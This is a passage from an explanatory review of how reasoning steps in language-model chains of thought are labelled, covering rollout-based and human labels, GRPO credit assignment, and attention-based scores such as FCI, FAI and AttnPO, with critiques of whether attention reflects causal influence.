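# Labelling Reasoning Steps from a Model's Internal Signals, and When Attention Tracks Causal Influence

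## Reasoning steps, their labels and the attention mechanism

A large language model writes text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Current models usually write out their working before answering a hard question. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or a trace. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes its form as a question, then reasoning steps, then an answer. People who train or audit these models often want to label each step by whether it is right, whether it helped, or whether the model could have done without it.

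Human experts can supply such labels, but they are expensive. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods, first by running the model many times and later by using signals from the model itself, such as attention weights, token probabilities and intermediate vectors. Most of this work uses open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. It is unclear whether the results carry over to larger models or other subjects.

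### Cutting a trace into steps

There is no agreed definition of a reasoning step. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, groups existing ways of splitting the text into four: by token or sentence, by paragraph, during generation (at special tokens or where the model's uncertainty jumps), and by asking a model to split it. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of papers split by paragraph, with a boundary at every blank line. Its own rule also requires sentence-ending punctuation before the blank line, which keeps code and long algebra in one piece. It doesn't use a language model to split the text, because the boundaries change from run to run and the model sometimes alters the text.

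Other researchers split reasoning traces at marker phrases. *ATTNPO* (2026) treats "First" as a boundary only after a blank line, but "Wait" as a boundary anywhere, because "Wait" often opens a needless re-check, which the method aims to isolate. The method therefore builds a guess about redundancy into the segmentation before scoring any steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a test of marker-based splitting on 545 traces from one model answering hard science questions. The splitter found an average of 62.1 steps per trace, and 91.5% of them matched a reference segmentation. Nearly all the errors merged separate steps. Another language model, GPT-5 Mini, produced the reference, so the figure measures agreement between two automatic methods.

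### Four things a label can mean

The most familiar label is correctness. A step is correct if it is true and follows from what precedes it. This definition is hard to apply after the first mistake, because a later step may follow from a false premise. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels each prefix (the question plus all steps so far), and a prefix that contains an error stays wrong whatever steps follow.

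A step's value is the chance of reaching the right final answer from that point on. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, borrow the notation of reinforcement learning, where s is the text so far and a is the next step:

Q(s, a) = probability that the final answer is correct, given s followed by a

Its advantage is the change in that chance:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the chance of success before the step, averaged over what the model might write next. In one of their examples, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a poorer position raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by value keeps the first step and discards the second. Both quantities also depend on which model finishes the solution. A very strong model succeeds from almost any position and a very weak one fails from all of them, so most advantages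 are near zero with either model.

A step is necessary if the right answer depends on it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define necessity as the probability that the answer becomes wrong when a faulty version replaces the step and the model regenerates the rest. Pruning steps by an estimate of this kind cut one 72-billion-parameter model's solutions to grade-school word problems from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. Correctness labels don't distinguish necessary steps from correct but unnecessary ones. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, added true but useless steps to solutions, including duplicates and circular arguments, and found that existing step evaluators had difficulty distinguishing them from necessary ones.

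An invented example shows how much the four can differ. The model is asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 40 and gets the right answer half the time.

| Step | Correct? | Value after it | Advantage | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Adding these one at a time would take 40 additions." | No (it takes 39) | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
| 2. "Pair the ends instead: 1 + 40, 2 + 39 and so on, each making 41." | Yes | 0.90 | +0.40 | Yes |
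| 3. "Forty numbers make 20 pairs." | Yes | 0.95 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 4. "20 × 41 = 820." | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 5. "Check: 41 × 20 = 820." | Yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |

"Necessary" here means that the step supplies something the derivation needs and does not yet have. Step 1 is false but harmless. Step 5 gets full marks for correctness and value but adds nothing. Steps 3 and 4 are necessary, but the model would almost always have got them right, so their advantage is tiny. Only the plan in step 2 has a clearly higher advantage, and labelling by prefix would mark it wrong because of the error in step 1. Real traces contain such errors too. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a training method that grades the steps of solutions with correct final answers, has a category for invalid steps among its five.

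### Labels from people and from rollouts

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected at OpenAI and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these were the most useful for training it. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Choosing the highest-scored of many sampled solutions to each problem gave the correct answer on 78.2% of a held-out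 set.

Even these labels mix two of the four meanings. The instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. For most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. In the example above, a strict labeller would have stopped at the miscounted additions, before reaching the plan.

Rollout labelling does away with the labeller. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took a partial solution ending at the step in question and had a model complete it N times. Each completion is a rollout. If M of the N rollouts reach the known correct answer, then:

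soft label = M / N

hard label = 1 if M is at least 1, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates value, and the hard label is a very lenient version of it. With the eight rollouts per step that Wang and colleagues used for their training data, step 1 of the example would get a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, although it is false. They compared their labels with manual ones on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched the manual ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they added more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives.

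On harder problems, the gap between value and correctness appears in the trained models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one reward model on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples and another on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. They tested both on finding the first wrong step in a solution, scored by F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The model trained on rollout labels averaged 40.1, and the one trained on human labels averaged 56.5. At picking the best of eight complete answers, the rollout-trained model scored higher, 65.9 against 64.9. The one-point difference is small, but the reversal fits their explanation that rollouts measure future success rather than whether the current step is sound.

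Rollouts also take a lot of compute. A trace of 100 steps with 50 rollouts per step needs 5,000 rollouts. If each rollout runs to the length of the original trace, the model writes 99 further steps from the first position, 98 from the second and so on, for a total of 50 × 4,950 = 247,500 steps. The estimates are still rough. Near a success rate of one half, a value from 50 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such values has a standard error of about 0.10, so an advantage of 0.05 cannot be reliably distinguished from zero. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces the number of rollouts by using binary search to find the first error. For 100 steps, this takes about seven positions, or 350 rollouts, but leaves most steps without their own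 value.

### One reward for the whole response

Much current training uses no step labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest kind of post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such rewards are easy to obtain but don't show which step caused success or failure.

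Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm of this type. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set it out, the trainer samples a group of responses to one question and computes for each:

advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token in the response then receives that same number. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the solution in the table is one of the correct responses, its false remark, its plan and its idle check all get +1.73. This advantage compares whole responses, unlike the advantage in the table, which compares the moments before and after one step. To give the plan more credit, a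 trainer needs step labels for very many traces. That is too many for people to label, and labelling them with rollouts would take a lot of compute.

### How attention works

Attention weights are appealing largely because the model already computes them. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and its contents at a given layer are the hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the vector and passes the sum on. A layer consists of a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

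A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. At each position i, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value vector v(i), which has nothing to do with the value of a step. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what would be useful at this position, the key encodes what the position offers to others, and the value vector is the content that gets passed along. The head compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

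score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, m)), summing over all m ≤ i

The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) × v(j), summing over all j ≤ i

Another learned matrix maps this output to the dimension of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream at position i. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model with seven billion parameters typically has around 30 layers with around 30 heads each, so a single trace produces about 900 tables of weights. An attention-based label has to reduce these tables to one number per step.

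Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions, so information from an earlier step must pass through at least one attention head to reach a later token. The head multiplies the information from each position by an attention weight, so the weight appears to measure how much the head uses that position.

### Causal influence and faithful proxies

Whether the model used a step is a causal question, and a definite answer requires specifying an intervention on the step and an outcome to measure. The step's causal influence is how much that outcome changes under that intervention. Researchers have chosen quite different pairs of intervention and outcome. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete a step, leave the later text unchanged and measure the probability the model assigns to each later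 step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a step and uses the model's final answer as the outcome. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, has the model generate the later text again.

These choices differ partly in what happens between the step and the answer. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines a cause's total effect as the whole consequence of setting it to some level, and its direct effect as the consequence with all intermediate variables held fixed. Pearl's standard example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis, so its direct effect could be harmful while its total effect is not. For a reasoning step, the intermediate variables are the later steps. If we change step 4 of the example to "20 × 41 = 840" and keep the check that follows it,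 the answer probably stays at 820, so the direct effect is small. If we let the model rewrite the later steps, it may catch the error or copy it, so the total effect could be large. If we delete step 4 instead, the model will most likely just do the multiplication again.

A step's total effect can be measured in more than one way, because models sample their text at random. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) compares two methods on a small four-step decision process. With fresh random draws for the later steps, a step with no path to the outcome scored exactly the same as a decisive one. With the original run's draws reused, the idle steps scored exactly zero, but the decisive step also scored zero in one run out of ten. The estimate by Yu and colleagues seems vulnerable to the first problem, since it counts failures after a replacement without subtracting those that would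 have happened anyway. If the idle remark in step 1 is replaced with another idle remark, half the continuations still fail, which would give the original remark a necessity of 0.50.

A faithful proxy is a score that takes little compute and ranks steps in the same order as their effects under a stated intervention. Only the order has to match, and only for that intervention. A score can be faithful for deleting a step with the later text held fixed, yet useless for predicting what happens when the model writes a new continuation. A faithful score also doesn't give the direction of a step's effect. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) points out that later reasoning can depend equally on a step that pushes the solution towards the right answer and one that pushes it away. An attention score that tracked this dependence perfectly could rate the pairing plan and an error that ruins the solution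 equally high if they were in the same position, so a trainer would still need another signal to decide which to reward.

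## Labels from the attention that later steps pay to earlier ones

One precedent for attention-based labels comes from reinforcement learning on human preferences, where a separate reward model gives a single score to each finished response. The reward model is usually a transformer too, so it has attention weights of its own. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, averaged the weights over the heads of its last layer and took the row for the final token, where the model produces its score. They rescaled this row to add up to 1 over the response and gave each token a share of the score:

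reward for token t = weight of token t × score of the whole response

With a score of 6, a token that receives 10% of the attention earns 0.6.

Chan and colleagues also proved that a model that is optimal under these rewards is optimal under the original one. The shares always add up to the full score, so the best response stays the best. The same reasoning applies to equal shares, or even random ones, so the proof doesn't show that attention finds the right tokens. A comparison with equal shares is more informative. The figures are average rewards during training:

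| Task | One reward at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summarising posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, equal shares produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward, however it was weighted. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than a single reward at the end, so the attention weights seem to have carried useful information there. On the same task, using the attention of the model being trained instead of the reward model's did only about as well as a single reward. That is a concern for work on reasoning, where a program often checks the answer, so there is no reward model and the only attention available is that of the model being trained.

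Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total, and a bad sentence in a well-scored response is still rewarded.

### Forward Context Influence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, use attention to decide where to spend rollouts. Their method, AttnRL, modifies an earlier algorithm called TreeRL, which samples several responses to a question, picks points inside them and samples new continuations from each point. TreeRL estimates each point's value V from these continuations, using the soft label described earlier. The point's advantage combines two comparisons, one with the start of the tree and one with the previous branching point:

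advantage = [(V − V at the start) + (V − V at the previous point)] / √n

where n is the number of continuations below the point. If V rises from 0.50 at both earlier points to 0.75, with four continuations below, the advantage is (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. Attention doesn't enter this formula. A poor attention label wastes rollouts, but the credit still comes from checked answers.

TreeRL branches at the tokens where the model was most uncertain. AttnRL chooses steps by attention instead:

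1. It cuts the response at every blank line, runs the finished text through the model once and combines the token-to-token weights into step-to-step weights α(j, k), the attention that step j gives to step k. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they sum or average the token weights.
2. For each head, it adds up the attention that step k receives from steps at least four places later: y(k) = Σ α(j, k), for j from k + 4 to the last step.
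3. It takes the largest y(k) over all heads in all layers. This is the step's Forward Context Influence, or FCI.
4. It keeps the 20% of steps with the highest FCI and branches at the two earliest of them.

The gap of four comes from *Thought Anchors*, in which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They used the gap to focus on distant connections. They measured it in sentences, so a gap of four blank-line steps usually covers more text. They also averaged the attention from later sentences, whereas AttnRL adds it up.

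An invented trace of eight steps shows how the score works. The first four rows give the head A weights that count towards the score. In head B, each step divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier steps, so step 5 gives one fifth to each of five steps and step 6 gives one sixth to each of six.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, from step 5 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
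| Head A, from step 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Head A, from step 7 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | – |
| Head A, from step 8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Sum for head A | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Sum for head B | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| FCI (the larger sum) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Steps 5 to 8 score 0 whatever they contain, because no step comes four places after them. The top 20% of eight steps is 1.6, which rounds to two. Head A alone would select steps 3 and 4. With both heads, the method selects steps 1 and 3, because it takes the maximum across heads, and head B raises step 1's score above step 4's even though it does not single out any step.

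### Why the sum favours early steps

The effect of head B grows with the length of the trace. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 steps, the sum is 3.10 for step 1, 0.63 for step 50 and 0.07 for step 90. The top 20% of steps are then steps 1 to 20, and AttnRL would branch at steps 1 and 2.

Most of this bias arises because earlier steps have more later steps to receive attention from. Step 1 has 96, while step 90 has only seven. Averaging over the later steps instead of adding gives 0.032 for step 1, 0.013 for step 50 and 0.010 for step 90, so step 1 scores about three times as high as step 90 rather than 43 times. The remaining bias comes from dilution. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so the share available to any one step shrinks as the trace gets longer, and early steps receive some of their attention when there are few other steps to share it with.

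Proximity has the opposite effect. Heads tend to give more attention to nearby text, and a late step has only nearby successors, which raises its average. Bogdan and colleagues describe both effects and see no reason for them to cancel out. They note that the gap of four doesn't fully correct for proximity, although exploratory checks gave them no evidence that position invalidated their findings. If attention is summed instead of averaged, the difference in the number of successors probably outweighs proximity in most long traces.

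Software that saves memory by discarding tokens with little accumulated attention has the same problem. The survey *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports Jo and Shin's finding that these totals compare tokens unfairly, because the number of scores added up differs from token to token. They repeatedly multiply past scores by a "forgetting factor", which reduces the totals of older tokens more. For reasoning steps, it may be simpler to compare each step's score with those of steps at the same relative position in other traces.

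A step's position may itself also affect its influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the information each token draws on shifts towards the start of the sequence in deeper layers, regardless of content. An early plan can also shape everything that follows it. But a trainer already knows each step's position, so an attention label is worth computing only if it predicts influence better than position does.

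### What AttnRL's experiments show

Liu and colleagues tested FCI by disrupting attention. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME24 and AIME25, the 2024 and 2025 problems from a US mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem. In each run they set one step's attention values to zero. They drew the step at random from the top 20% by FCI, from the other 80%, or from the top 20% by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty as it wrote the step. Accuracy fell in all three conditions, most for the high-FCI steps, less for the high-entropy steps and least for the low-FCI steps.

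They then sorted the disruptions into five bins by their position in the response and found that earlier disruptions did more damage. High-FCI steps are likely to be early ones, so the larger drop in the first result could come from their content, their position, or both. Comparing high- and low-FCI steps at the same position would help to separate the two, but Liu and colleagues describe no such matching. They also did not match the steps for entropy. The high-entropy condition shows that disrupting high-FCI steps does more damage as a group, but the groups may also differ in position.

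The intervention also tends to be larger for high-FCI steps. By definition, they receive more attention from later steps in at least one head, so setting that attention to zero removes more of what the model was using. The result is still evidence about the effect of removing attention to a step, but it doesn't measure how much the answer would change if the model had written a different step.

For the training experiments, Liu and colleagues report average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

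| Model | Before training | GRPO | TreeRL | AttnRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.7 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 66.0 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 68.7 |

They also compared the smaller model with DeepScaleR-Preview, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained for 1,750 steps on responses of up to 24,000 tokens. DeepScaleR-Preview averaged 56.5 and did slightly better than AttnRL on two of the six benchmarks. AttnRL needed 500 training steps with responses of up to 8,000 tokens.

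Only part of the gain comes from the choice of branching points. Switching TreeRL to attention-based branching, with nothing else changed, raised its average from 55.1 to 56.3. The other 0.9 points came from adaptive sampling, which gives harder problems more rollouts and keeps the training batches full of useful examples. Adaptive sampling also uses FCI, but to measure difficulty. It skips new rollouts on problems whose average FCI is below the mean, because the model had usually answered those correctly every time. FCI could work for this purpose even if it didn't identify the influential steps within a solution.

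### Preplan and anchor tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, label individual tokens and use the labels to change how much credit each token receives. They first sort the heads by how far back they look. For each head, they compute the average distance between a response token t and the earlier tokens s it attends to:

distance = average over t of Σ weight(t, s) × (t − s)

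The 30% of heads with the shortest distances are local heads, and the 30% with the longest are global heads. Averaging the weights within each group gives one local map and one global map, and each map gives one score per token.

The first score is the Windowed Average Attention Distance, or WAAD, which measures how far back the local heads look when the model writes token t:

WAAD(t) = Σ local weight(t, s) × min(t − s, 10), summing over all s ≤ t

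The minimum stops very distant tokens from dominating. Suppose a token gives 0.7 of its local attention to the previous token, 0.2 to one three places back and 0.1 to one 40 places back, which counts as 10. Its WAAD is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.3. A token with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of its attention at distances of 1, 8 and 40 has a WAAD of 7.6. Low values are typical inside a stock phrase, where each word follows easily from the last. Peaks tend to come at tokens that start a new phrase or idea, which Li and colleagues call preplan tokens.

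The second score, Future Attention Influence or FAI, measures the attention a token receives later:

FAI(s) = average of global weight(t, s), for t from s + 10 to s + 100

If the response ends sooner, the average stops there. Tokens with high FAI are anchors. On 70 grade-school math problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks fell on a WAAD peak or just after one, compared with 36.9% expected by chance. Li and colleagues describe this as a rhythm in which the model looks back to plan, then writes an anchor. It seems to be only a tendency, since almost half the anchors don't fit it.

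Their training method multiplies the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5. In the earlier GRPO example, a selected token in a correct response would go from +1.73 to +2.60, and one in a wrong response from −0.58 to −0.87. They compared three ways of choosing the tokens:

- Local-chunk credit selects the tokens with the largest change in WAAD from one token to the next.
- Global-anchor credit selects the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI.
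- Coupled rhythm credit starts from the anchors but looks for those that follow almost automatically from the preceding words. It moves part of their bonus back to the preplan token that introduced them.

The sign of the advantage still comes from the final answer, so a mistaken anchor in a correct response receives extra credit. Li and colleagues say that the method doesn't assess whether individual steps are correct, and that they don't regard attention as a complete causal account of the reasoning.

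Fast attention software discards the attention weights as it runs, so the researchers kept an extra copy of the model and passed each finished response through it once to get them. This made training steps 2.0% to 3.3% longer.

### The perturbation test

To see whether anchors influence later text, Li and colleagues replaced single tokens on the same 70 problems. At each chosen position, they substituted the model's most probable candidates one at a time and let the model continue, always choosing the most probable next token. They compared the new text with the original by Jaccard overlap, the number of content words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI positions. It was lower at high-FAI positions in 87.14% of trials, which would correspond to 61 of the 70 problems.

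One of the examples begins "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days". Changing "much", which has high FAI, to "long" led the model to answer a different question and get the problem wrong, with an overlap of 0.255. Changing "over", which has low FAI, to "in" left the rest of the solution unchanged. But "over 30 days" and "in 30 days" mean the same thing here, while "how much" and "how long" don't. Another possible explanation, then, is that FAI is high where the likely alternatives to a token differ in meaning. Those tokens could have a large effect whether or not later tokens attend to them.

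Li and colleagues don't describe matching the high- and low-FAI positions for entropy or place in the response. Both could affect the overlap, since an uncertain model may have more varied candidates and an early change leaves more text to rewrite. The direction of any position bias is less clear than for FCI, because FAI is an average and early tokens don't gain from having more successors. Li and colleagues found that high-FAI tokens become more common towards the final answer, and attribute this to the model consolidating its earlier reasoning. Proximity could produce the same pattern, because the average for a late token covers only the few tokens that follow it.

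Low overlap shows that the text changed, but it doesn't show that the token was necessary or raised the chance of success. Changing "much" to "many" gave an overlap of only 0.383, yet the model still reached the right answer by a slightly different route.

### Whether training gains validate the labels

The training experiments in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* have better controls, because Li and colleagues also gave the same kind of bonus to random tokens and to high-entropy tokens. The first three columns below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with responses limited to 1,024 or 8,192 tokens. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

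| Tokens with extra credit | 4B model, 1,024 | 8B model, 1,024 | 4B model, 8,192 | Countdown | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 52.6 | 83.9 |
| Random | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 | 55.0 | 89.3 |
| High entropy | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 57.7 | 90.3 |
| Local-chunk | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 91.4 |
| Global-anchor | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 60.4 | 93.2 |
| Coupled rhythm | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

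On mathematics, giving the bonus to random or high-entropy tokens made little difference, so neither the bonus alone nor entropy alone is likely to explain the gains from attention. Giving it to the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the 8B model's average from 39.4 to 33.1, which is good evidence that FAI identifies tokens that are useful to reinforce. On ZebraLogic, however, giving it to random tokens produced 5.4 of the 9.6 points gained over GRPO, so comparing only with GRPO would have overstated the contribution of attention.

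A control for position is missing. It could give the bonus to randomly chosen tokens that are spread through the response in the same way as the anchors. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from position.

The gains also depend on how Li and colleagues read the attention maps. When they used all heads instead of only the global ones, global-anchor credit averaged 36.7 on the 4B model, slightly below plain GRPO. Counting attention from the token itself onwards, instead of starting ten tokens later, reduced the average to 34.8. The results therefore support one way of filtering attention rather than received attention in general. These comparisons use the same benchmarks as the main results, so the chosen settings may suit those benchmarks particularly well.

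Some outside evidence on AttnRL comes from Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*. They compared ways of choosing branching points, without any training, by measuring how often a tree of rollouts contained at least one correct answer. Random points scored 10.0, high-entropy tokens 12.0, evenly spaced points 13.3, AttnRL's attention-based points 14.7 and high-entropy sentences 17.3. Even spacing ignores content, yet it gained 3.3 points over random choice, compared with 4.7 for attention. They also retrained AttnRL on two other models. It averaged 21.3 on a 3-billion-parameter model, against 21.7 for TreeRL, and 30.7 on a 4-billion-parameter model, against 30.3. This isn't an exact replication, because they were testing a competing method and used models without prior reasoning training, but the advantage over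 TreeRL was much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found.

A more direct check would compare the chosen steps with measured changes in value. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports such a check for other branching signals. In one trace from a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers sampled 16 completions at each of 128 possible branching points to estimate the chance of success. They then summed the absolute changes in that chance at the ten points each signal chose. The total was 0.44 for entropy and 1.56 for a signal based on shifts in the model's provisional answer.

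Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison for FCI. Their closest result is that more problems had both correct and incorrect new continuations with attention-based branching than with entropy-based branching. This mix shows that the answer was still undecided at the branching point, but it doesn't show that the step chosen there helped decide it.

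## Labels from the attention that the final answer pays to each step

FCI and FAI measure the attention that a step or token receives from later text. In reasoning models, we can also look specifically at attention from the final solution, because these models usually write their solution twice. They first write a long stretch of working, with checks and false starts, then a special token that ends it, and then a short, tidy solution. To write this final solution, the model has to select the parts of the working that it needs. If it does so through attention, the steps that receive little attention from the final solution are candidates for the label "redundant".

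Researchers mostly want this label to shorten reasoning. Models often keep checking an answer they already have. A trainer can discourage this by giving long responses a lower reward, but that penalizes the plan that solved the problem as much as the repeated checks. *ATTNPO*, by Nie, Ding and colleagues, uses attention from the final solution to target the penalty at the repeated checks.

### Finding heads that ignore redundant steps

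AttnPO splits the reasoning at the marker phrases described earlier, then merges the segments that are too short. A short segment that opens with a phrase of doubt ("Wait", "Let me double-check") joins the text after it, so re-checks stay separate from the reasoning before them. A short summary ("So", "Therefore") joins the text before it. A short segment that moves to the next step ("Now", "Next") joins the text after it, unless that text opens with a phrase of doubt.

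Each attention head then gives each step a score:

score(k) = Σ weight(m, n) / number of tokens in step k

The sum runs over every token m of the final solution and every token n of step k. The attention to every step comes from the same final-solution tokens, so early steps don't score higher because more steps follow them, as they do with FCI. Dividing by the step's length stops long steps from scoring highly just because they contain more tokens.

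Nie and colleagues needed steps with known labels to find out which heads are informative. They chose 300 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight and, for each question, took the correct response of median length. Three language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled every step as necessary, redundant or uncertain. The researchers kept only steps on which all three agreed, and only traces that contained both necessary and redundant steps.

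Nie and colleagues measured each head by its step ranking accuracy, which is the share of necessary–redundant pairs in a trace where the necessary step has the higher score. A trace with three necessary and two redundant steps has six pairs, so a head that orders five of them correctly gets 83%. A head with no preference gets about 50%. The best head averaged 95% across traces in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Most heads were at or below 50%. They call the few accurate heads Key-Focus Heads and found them mainly in the middle and late layers. Combining several heads helped only slightly, so AttnPO averages the scores of the best three.

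The ranking of heads also seems stable. Nie and colleagues repeated the measurement after 500 and 1,000 steps of training with a length penalty and correlated the heads' accuracies with their starting values. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.88 for the smaller model, and 0.93 and 0.89 for the larger one. This suggests a trainer can choose the heads once, before training starts. But the correlations cover all heads, and AttnPO uses only three, so the best few could still change during training.

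### What the 95% measures

Nie and colleagues deliberately used easy questions because nobody could reliably label the steps on hard ones. On hard problems, a model explores, and an abandoned attempt can look redundant even though it helped. Requiring the judges to be unanimous removed more doubtful cases. Before that filter, the judges agreed only moderately, at 0.59 for the smaller model's traces and 0.64 for the larger one's, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best heads' scores of 95% and 96% therefore apply to clear cases from easy questions, and could be much lower on the steps where a trainer most needs help.

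The accuracy also depends on the judges' instructions, under which re-checking correct reasoning or solving the problem again by another method is usually redundant. On an easy question, most such steps come after the model has found the answer. Always choosing the earlier step might therefore get many pairs right, but Nie and colleagues don't report how well this would do. The large number of heads below 50% fits this explanation, since a head that attends more to text near the final answer would give the late re-checks higher scores.

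Attention could also depend on wording, because the final solution repeats much of the working and some heads may attend to whichever passage contains the words that the model is about to write. In the earlier example of adding the numbers from 1 to 40, "820" appears in both the multiplication and the check that follows. A head that responds to the number could attend to either, although only the multiplication supplies something new.

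Nie and colleagues chose the Key-Focus Heads because they agreed with the judgments of three language models that had read the text. They didn't choose them by changing a step and measuring the effect on the answer. A Key-Focus Head predicts well which steps these models label redundant, at least on easy problems, but that doesn't show whether it also predicts causal influence.

### Deleting high- and low-scoring steps

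One experiment in *ATTNPO* does involve an intervention, and it uses harder problems, from AIME 2024. The researchers took traces with correct answers and scored the steps with the single best head. They removed either the highest-scoring 30% of steps or the lowest-scoring 30%, added a sentence saying the thinking was finished, and had the model write a final solution. The success rate fell when they removed the high-scoring steps but changed little when they removed the low-scoring ones.

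This is useful evidence that the scores carry over from easy questions to hard ones. But success was measured by pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten still has a 97% chance of passing. Removing the low-scoring steps could therefore have considerably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy with little effect on pass@32.

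Nie and colleagues also don't describe controls such as removing random steps or matching the two groups for position or length. The high-scoring group may often include the sentence that states the answer, and removing that sentence would hurt performance even if the rest of the ranking were poor. Because the test removes steps in bulk, it provides little evidence about any single step.

### From a score to a training signal

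AttnPO calls a step redundant if its score falls below a threshold:

threshold = p² × (tokens in the final solution / tokens in the whole response)

Here p is the share of the model's rollouts on that question that are correct. The fraction in brackets is roughly the score every step would get if attention were spread evenly. The attention weights from each solution token sum to 1, so those from a 200-token solution sum to 200, which is 0.1 per token when spread over a 2,000-token response. If every rollout is correct, p is 1 and the threshold in this example is 0.1.

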